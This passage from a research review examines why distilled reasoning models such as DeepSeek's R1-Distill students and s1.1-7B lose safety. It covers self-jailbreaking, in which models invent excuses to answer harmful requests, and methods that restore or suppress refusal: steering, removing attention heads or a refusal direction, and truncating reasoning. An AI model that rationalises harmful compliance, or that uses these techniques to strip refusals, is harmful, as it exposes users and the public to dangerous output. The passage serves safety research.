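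The students probably learned little about safety from the reasoning samples, because an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote them before the training stage in which DeepSeek rewarded harmless responses.

#### What this changes about self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach treat self-jailbreaking as a failure of models that were safe before their reasoning training, when their attack success rate was below 5%. For the 7B and 8B R1-Distill students, that figure probably comes from related chat models, since DeepSeek trained these students from base models.

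Both students also made excuses for answering harmful requests. If DeepSeek's data contained no refusals, a student can evidently self-jailbreak without having been trained to refuse. The excuses would then come from general knowledge of what is harmful or illegal and a habit of solving whatever problem the user sets.

Yong and Bach also asked three reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to classify the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe. Each model labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Yong and Bach take this as evidence that the models retained their understanding of harm. The Llama student's understanding may not have come from safety training. All the requests in the test were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

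### STAR-1's gains as learning

Wang and colleagues trained five of the six R1-Distill students on STAR-1, all but the 70B model. Those five had no safety training before distillation, so STAR-1 can't have made them safer by restoring refusals that distillation had removed.

The table shows average safety rates over four tests. The last column gives the share of unsafe responses that STAR-1 eliminated. For the 1.5B student, this is 54.5 / (100 − 35.8).

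| Student | Before STAR-1 | After STAR-1 | Gain in points | Related chat model | Unsafe responses eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.5 | 81.6% | 85% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 47.9 | 80.7% | 88% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 38.9 | 85.0% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 31.1 | 86.5% | 88% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 27.7 | 88.0% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues note that the gain shrinks as the models get larger, and suggest that larger models already behave more safely because of better pretraining and alignment. Pretraining is a plausible reason, but alignment is not, because the 14B and 32B students started from base models too. Training on STAR-1 eliminated 85% to 88% of unsafe responses at every size, so the larger models gained fewer points mainly because they had fewer unsafe responses to eliminate.

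The 7B student's "fraction recovered" is 1.36, or 47.9 / (80.7 − 45.4). This means only that the student became safer than a related chat model, because the related chat models weren't the students' starting points.

By contrast, s1.1-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so distillation did make it less safe. Yet after training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples, the two 7B students were almost equally safe on StrongREJECT, at 99.7% for s1.1-7B in Xie and colleagues' experiment and 99.0% for the R1-Distill student. Earlier safety training makes no visible difference with this much safety data, perhaps because 1,000 examples are enough for either student.

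A difference might still exist with fewer safety examples. Ten were nearly enough for s1.1-7B, while *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was clearly less safe with 100 than with 1,000. One would expect this if s1.1-7B had kept some of its earlier safety training and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had none to keep. But the differences in learning rate, safety examples and tests could also explain it.

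### A before-and-after study with one true pair

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the effect of distillation on all six R1-Distill models. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark with multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can identify risky content and open questions that test whether it declines risky requests.

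The "before" measurements come from chat models that matched the students in size. Only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was a student's actual starting model, going by DeepSeek's list. The table compares this model and its student with the next two largest pairs.

| Chat model and student | Risks identified | Risky requests refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, not a true pair | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
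| Qwen 32B, not a true pair | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B, true pair | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

The two Qwen students did worse than the chat models on all three measures, but this doesn't show that distillation made them less safe, because they may never have learned what the chat models learned.

In the true pair, the model became worse at identifying risks, but it refused slightly more requests and gave half as many harmful replies. The percentages fit a set of 463 requests, so harmful replies fell from 32 to 16. That drop is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but the rise in refusals is small enough to be chance.

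This happened despite very long training. At the batch size DeepSeek reports, two to three passes through the data take about 25,000 to 38,000 gradient steps, compared with 315 for the 32B version of s1. If long reasoning training always erased refusals, the 70B student should have refused far less.

The result may not apply in English. Zhang and colleagues think the Llama models improved because they had seen little Chinese before and the distillation data contained a lot of it. Their better Chinese could have hidden a loss of safety. The general samples may also have included refusals that helped preserve safe behaviour.

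The loss of accuracy in identifying risks was uneven across categories. The 70B model's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.2% on discrimination, barely changed on commercial violations, and rose from 71.7% to 88.9% on safety rules for specialised services. This unevenness fits forgetting better than suppression. But these are multiple-choice scores, and a model can get worse at choosing the right label without becoming more willing to discriminate.

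Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned all six students on about 50,000 samples of mixed safety and reasoning data. The 70B student's refusal rate rose the most, by 11.8 points. It was the only student with earlier safety training, but it also started with the lowest refusal rate. The researchers don't report how many of the samples were safety examples, and they tested only one amount, so the result is weak evidence about how quickly each student learned.

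### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to give the same doses of safety data to distilled students built from versions of one model with and without safety training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, are the obvious pair, but they differ in more than safety because the Instruct model has also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations. A better design would make two new chat models from the base model and keep Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a third comparison.

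| Student | Training before distillation |
|---|---|
| Never safe | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 21,000 ordinary instructions with all refusals removed |
| Once safe | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 20,000 of those instructions and 1,000 safety examples |
| Existing chat model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released |

The 1,000 safety examples could come from Bianchi and colleagues' data. STAR-1 draws on some of the same sources, so the researchers would first have to remove any requests that appear in both. They would then put all three models through the same reasoning distillation on the s1.1 data. Before continuing, they would have to check that the once-safe student had lost most of its refusals. If it hadn't, there would be little to recover, so they would need to distil it for longer.

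#### Doses and measures

Each student would then train on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 STAR-1 examples, with a copy trained on none for comparison. Every run should use the same learning rate and number of steps, with reasoning examples filling the rest of each batch. Otherwise, students given more safety examples would also train for longer. Repeating the training five times at each number of examples, with a new random sample each time except at 1,000, would show how much the results vary by chance.

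Training three students at seven doses, five times each, takes 105 runs. Wang and colleagues trained an 8B model on STAR-1 in 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. At that speed, all the runs would take about 79 hours on the same machine, though the long reasoning examples would probably increase the time.

The main measure would be the number of examples a student needs to make half of its total gain on StrongREJECT. A higher ratio of the never-safe student's number to the once-safe student's would be stronger evidence of retained safety.

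Three further tests would show what the students had learned:

- XSTest, before distillation and after each dose, to see whether a student regains its earlier judgement about harmless requests or just refuses more.
- Requests from one category of harm, such as privacy, that the researchers leave out of the STAR-1 examples but not out of the once-safe student's original training.
- Mathematics problems, to measure any loss of reasoning accuracy.

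#### Expected results

| Explanation | Examples the never-safe student needs | Judgement on XSTest | Refusal in the left-out category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | About as many as the once-safe student | Similar in both | Weak in both |
| Suppression | Many times more | The once-safe student regains its earlier judgement | Much stronger in the once-safe student |
| Missing coverage | Somewhat more | Somewhat better in the once-safe student | Strong in both |
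| Self-jailbreaking | More, if excuses cause most failures | The once-safe student regains its earlier judgement | Stronger in the once-safe student, where the excuses are similar |

If safety and reasoning really conflicted, all three students would lose accuracy in mathematics, even with reasoning examples in every batch.

Refusal might be so easy to learn that all three students refuse nearly everything after two examples. The ratio would then be uninformative, and the researchers would have to lower the learning rate until the curves separated. XSTest could still be informative, because two examples can hardly teach a student which requests to refuse and which to answer.

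The existing chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would help interpret a negative result. A thousand examples is light safety training, and the once-safe student might lose its effect completely. If the once-safe student learned no faster than the never-safe student but the chat model learned much faster, more thorough safety training might survive distillation where light training does not. The chat model's other training could also explain its speed, so the researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with a once-safe student given much more safety training.

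## Recovery without any safety examples

Several groups have made distilled students start refusing again without training them on safety examples, by changing their internal activity, removing parts of the network or cutting their reasoning short. Safety examples therefore can't be the source of everything a student regains. Another group, also without training on safety examples, tried to prevent the loss of safety by limiting how much distillation changes the student. Some of these experiments still use safety data to decide what to change.

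### Harm recognition after distillation

Suppression requires a student that can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Yong and Bach's reasoning models labelled requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy, but every request in that test was harmful, so it couldn't measure whether the models can tell the two apart.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, on which a model that labels everything unsafe does no better than chance. It tested how well seven reasoning models (five R1-Distill students and two s1 students) and six ordinary chat models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Both groups scored almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers.

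Students can also find risks in their own reasoning. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) showed reasoning models an adversarial request and the trace they had written for it, then asked whether they had considered safety enough in the trace. The models identified a risk in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test. But the question prompted them to look for a risk, and they get no such prompt when they answer normally.

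A model can detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 got a harmful answer even though a probe partway through the network had marked them as dangerous. A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it to choose its answer.

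Prompting the student to use its existing knowledge doesn't reliably help either. In and colleagues told reasoning models to analyse the user's intent first and act accordingly, but many answers were still harmful. One printed trace shows s1's 3B student calling a request for sexist content unethical, then writing the content because the user asked for it. The trace includes a check for harm, so a missing check can't explain this failure.

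### Directions for compliance and perceived harm

Yong and Bach looked inside s1.1-7B to see what changes when it talks itself into answering. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of 3,584 numbers, called activations. A direction is a list of the same length that captures how activations differ between two kinds of behaviour. They found a direction for compliance in three steps:

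1. They wrote five pairs of opposing instructions. One instruction in each pair told the model always to help, and the other told it always to decline.
2. They gave the model 100 XSTest questions under both kinds of instruction and kept only the responses that followed them.
3. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the helpful responses and over the refusals. The difference between the two averages is the compliance direction.

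They found a direction for perceived harm the same way, using instructions to classify requests as unsafe or safe. Both directions came from the original Qwen chat model, which followed the opposing instructions better than s1.1-7B did.

Projecting an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation points that way. The calculation multiplies each number in the activation *h* by the matching number in the direction *v* and adds up the products. For example, if *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (3, −1), the result is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Yong and Bach then divide by the combined length of the directions from all layers, so that scores from different layers are comparable.

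At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B had a much higher compliance score than Qwen. The gap opened in the later layers. Distillation had therefore made the student more compliant before it wrote any excuses, so the excuses can't be the only cause of its harmful answers.

The excuses pushed it further in the same direction. The table shows the average changes in both scores across 102 hand-checked cases of self-jailbreaking, for the excuses and for the excuse-free sentences that Yong and Bach had the model write instead.

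| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

All six types of excuse had this effect. Treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance most (+4.4), and assuming the user meant well lowered perceived harm most (−4.1).

The text before the sentence was identical in both versions, so the excuse itself must have caused the difference in scores. But Yong and Bach don't report how often the student refused after the rewritten sentence, so the effect on its answers is less certain. Perceived harm would probably also fall somewhat in any model that has just read that a request might be innocent.

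The level of perceived harm is harder to interpret than the change in it, because the level depends on which tokens are used to compute the direction. Both s1.1-7B and Qwen appeared to perceive StrongREJECT requests as safe when Yong and Bach computed the direction from response tokens, but as clearly unsafe when they used prompt tokens. In the trace they examined with both methods, perceived harm fell at the excuses either way.

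### Steering the student back to refusal

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model writes, giving *h* + α*v*. Yong and Bach added the perceived-harm direction at every layer, just after an excuse. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, which means an accurate outline with some specific details. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.35, more of the answers became refusals. Steering against compliance also produced refusals.

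The two directions are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean identical). When Yong and Bach asked the model to classify a harmful request, steering against compliance made it decline the task, while steering against perceived harm made it call the request safe. So the first seems to affect the model's willingness to help, and the second its judgement of the request.

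These results suggest that s1.1-7B can still refuse, and that it does so when its perception of harm is strong enough. That fits suppression better than forgetting, because one direction per layer can hardly contain lost knowledge about many kinds of harm.

But steering can also force refusals that have nothing to do with the request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) raised refusal rates by steering ordinary chat models, so a refusal under steering doesn't show that distillation had been suppressing it. That study also steered with random directions to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the network in general. Yong and Bach report no such control for s1.1-7B, and no test of whether the steered student still answers harmless requests. If it refused those too, steering would have made it refuse without restoring its ability to tell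 harmful requests from harmless ones.

The steering experiments also cover only part of the problem, because they start from traces that contain an excuse, and many unsafe answers don't involve one. The higher compliance before the trace begins might explain many of those answers, but Yong and Bach don't report steering results for them.

### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* followed the student's apparent inclination to refuse through the whole trace. The researchers trained a probe to estimate the probability of a refusal from the activations in the last layer:

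P(refusal) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe reached over 95% accuracy with only 256 examples.

In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose during the trace and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning and begins its answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models showed little or no drop.

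The plateau may reflect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect either. Its training examples also all came from the final token of the prompt and trace, so its readings are less reliable in the middle of a trace than at the end.

#### Removing attention heads

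The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that cause the drop. The text that closes a trace is always the same, so whatever lowers the score after a harmful request must come from earlier tokens. The researchers therefore suspected attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

They passed each head's output through the probe separately and found that a small number of heads pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the ASR below 10%, whereas the two R1-Distill students in the study started at 31% to 32% on JailbreakBench. Switching off 10% more than doubled the probe's score, but the researchers didn't generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text collapse.

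Removing heads gives better evidence than steering that the model could already refuse, because it adds nothing to the network, so whatever produces the refusals must already be in the parts that remain. But a damaged model can also seem safe because its answers are useless. The paper reports no comparison with removing randomly chosen heads, and no results for the altered models on harmless requests or reasoning tests. The researchers warn that removing heads may harm other abilities.

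It is also unclear where this ability came from, since the two R1-Distill students started from base models. The cliff can show that something overrides refusal in these students, but not that they learned to refuse in earlier safety training.

#### Decisions in the first sentence

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* finds that the model decides whether to refuse much earlier in the trace. The researchers had R1-Distill-Llama-8B continue from different points in its traces and scored its compliance from 0 to 1. For 32 requests where the outcome depended on the trace, the first few sentences usually determined whether the model refused, and often the first sentence alone did.

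One test used a request about identity theft and five opening sentences, with 15 continuations of each. In the Llama student, an opening with "I'm trying to figure out how" led to an average compliance score of 0.98, while one with "someone is asking me how" led to 0.00. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same teacher. The phrase doesn't determine compliance by itself, because another opening with "I'm trying to figure out how" led to a score of only 0.18 in the Llama student.

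An early decision and a late cliff can both occur. The 32 requests were chosen because their outcomes varied, whereas the cliff is an average over harmful requests in general. But if the first sentence already determines that the student will comply, a high probe score later in the trace more likely reflects recognition of harm than an intention to refuse.

The importance of the first sentence may also help explain why so few safety examples can be enough. The student trained on 50 STAR-1 examples appeared to start its traces the way those examples do, and learning a new first sentence should take far fewer examples than learning about each kind of harm.

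The same study tested whether refusal depends on a single direction, as earlier work had found in chat models. Removing that direction made four reasoning models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of the original. Refusal in reasoning models therefore seems to be more entangled with other abilities than a single direction would suggest.

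### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest way to restore refusals is to stop the student from reasoning. Jiang and colleagues did this by starting each response with an empty trace. In a second condition, they supplied a one-sentence trace to the effect that the model could answer without much thought. In a third, they prolonged the reasoning by blocking the end of the trace up to ten times or until it reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives safety rates on StrongREJECT.

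| R1-Distill student | Normal trace | Empty trace | One-sentence trace | Extended trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| Llama 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

This method makes the smallest change of any zero-dose method. It changes no parameters and uses no direction or probe, yet the 7B student became as safe on this test as it did after training on all of STAR-1. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* similarly found that clipping the trace made the refusal cliff smaller and refusals more common.

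Part of the gain may come from how Jiang and colleagues measured safety. Their seven DeepSeek models averaged 47.9% on safety with normal traces, but 63.5% of their answers were safe when judged separately from the traces. So about 16 points of the improvement may come from removing unsafe traces that the judge would otherwise have counted, though the rest of the improvement is still large.

Yong and Bach attribute the effect to self-jailbreaking, since a student that doesn't reason can't write an excuse. Missing coverage explains it equally well, because the student may know how to refuse at once but not after a long trace. Self-jailbreaking is harder to reconcile with the finding that longer reasoning made all the students somewhat safer, since it also gave them more room for excuses. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning lets the model reconsider an unsafe plan.

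The result also appears in students that started from base models, so it doesn't show that old safety training is intact either. On WildJailbreak, the 7B student's safety rate rose from 49.6% to 89.2% with an empty trace, far above the 56.8% that Xie and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student may refuse very broadly when it can't reason, but Jiang and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates for this condition.

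### Limiting how far distillation moves the weights

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, tried to keep refusals from disappearing during distillation. Their method, SLowED, uses no safety data and has two parts.

Slow Tuning limits how much the weights change in each epoch. It measures the distance *D* the student has moved as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If *D* exceeds a limit τ, the method multiplies every change by τ/*D*, which shortens the move but keeps its direction. With a limit of 0.1 and a distance of 10, the student would keep only a hundredth of each change.

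Low-Entropy Masking excludes half of the tokens in the teacher's reasoning from training. It skips the tokens with the lowest entropy, where the student is least uncertain about the next token, on the view that copying them is rote learning.

Ma and colleagues trained three small models for ten epochs on GPT-3.5's solutions to reasoning problems. They measured safety on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. The safety and reasoning scores below come from the epoch with the best reasoning on tasks not used in training. The distances were measured at the end of training.

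| Student | Training | Safety rate | Reasoning accuracy | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 55.0% | 19.9% | 0 |
| | Ordinary distillation | 16.3% | 54.6% | 25.8 |
| | SLowED | 68.8% | 52.9% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 47.5% | 4.4% | 0 |
| | Ordinary distillation | 27.5% | 33.3% | 18.1 |
| | SLowED | 42.5% | 32.8% | 14.4 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | None | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| | Ordinary distillation | 45.0% | 29.8% | 29.7 |
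| | SLowED | 66.3% | 25.0% | 3.3 |

SLowED kept most of the reasoning gain, but the Qwen student scored only 36.0% on the kind of problem it had trained on, compared with 64.5% after ordinary distillation.

On its face, this suggests that weight drift causes the damage. Ma and colleagues build on earlier work that found a region around a safety-trained model's weights in which it stays safe. If ordinary distillation moves the student's weights out of that region and a smaller change doesn't, safety data isn't needed to protect its refusals. This would fit forgetting, because large changes overwrite more of what the student knew, but it would also fit suppression, because small changes might preserve the link between recognising harm and refusing.

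Ma and colleagues' other results make weight drift a less convincing explanation. The Llama student's weights moved 80% as far with SLowED as with ordinary distillation, yet its safety rate was 15 points higher. When they removed Slow Tuning and kept only the masking, the Qwen student's safety fell sharply in the early epochs, but its safety rate was still 63.8%, or four fewer requests handled safely than with both parts. Removing the masking instead lowered the rate to 55.0%. With 80 requests, each score has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the order of these versions is uncertain.

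The student's safety generally rose as the limit on weight changes was loosened from τ = 0.1 to τ = 10, even though loosening it should also have made the student less safe. Safety became less stable as τ increased, but at the loosest setting it reached 95% in the second epoch.

A more basic problem is that a model can be scored as safe because it can't answer. The model pages that Ma and colleagues cite are for base models, not chat models. In their printed examples, the original Qwen model responds to a harmful request by repeating one meaningless string, and the judge marks this as safe. The SLowED student produces the same string. A student that stays close to the original model may keep its inability to answer, while ordinary distillation may make the model less safe by teaching it to write coherent responses. The scores therefore can't show how much refusal SLowED preserved.

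Keeping weight changes small may not protect a model that does refuse harmful requests. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can still change a model's activations in harmful ways when only the weights are constrained, and that training should constrain both weights and activations.

Developers can also move a model's weights back toward the original model's after training. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tests a version of this on ordinary fine-tuned models, adding the original chat model's weights, multiplied by 0.5, to the fine-tuned weights. This method preserved less of the new skill than other defences did. Merging needs no safety examples, but it brings back the original model's weights, so a recovery wouldn't show that the fine-tuned model had kept its safety.

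A better test of weight drift would start with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives readable refusals, and distil it on the s1.1 data under several limits on weight change. It would need to compare students with similar reasoning accuracy and count garbled answers separately from refusals. If the students whose weights changed least refused most often, weight drift would be a much stronger explanation for the loss of safety in s1.1-7B.
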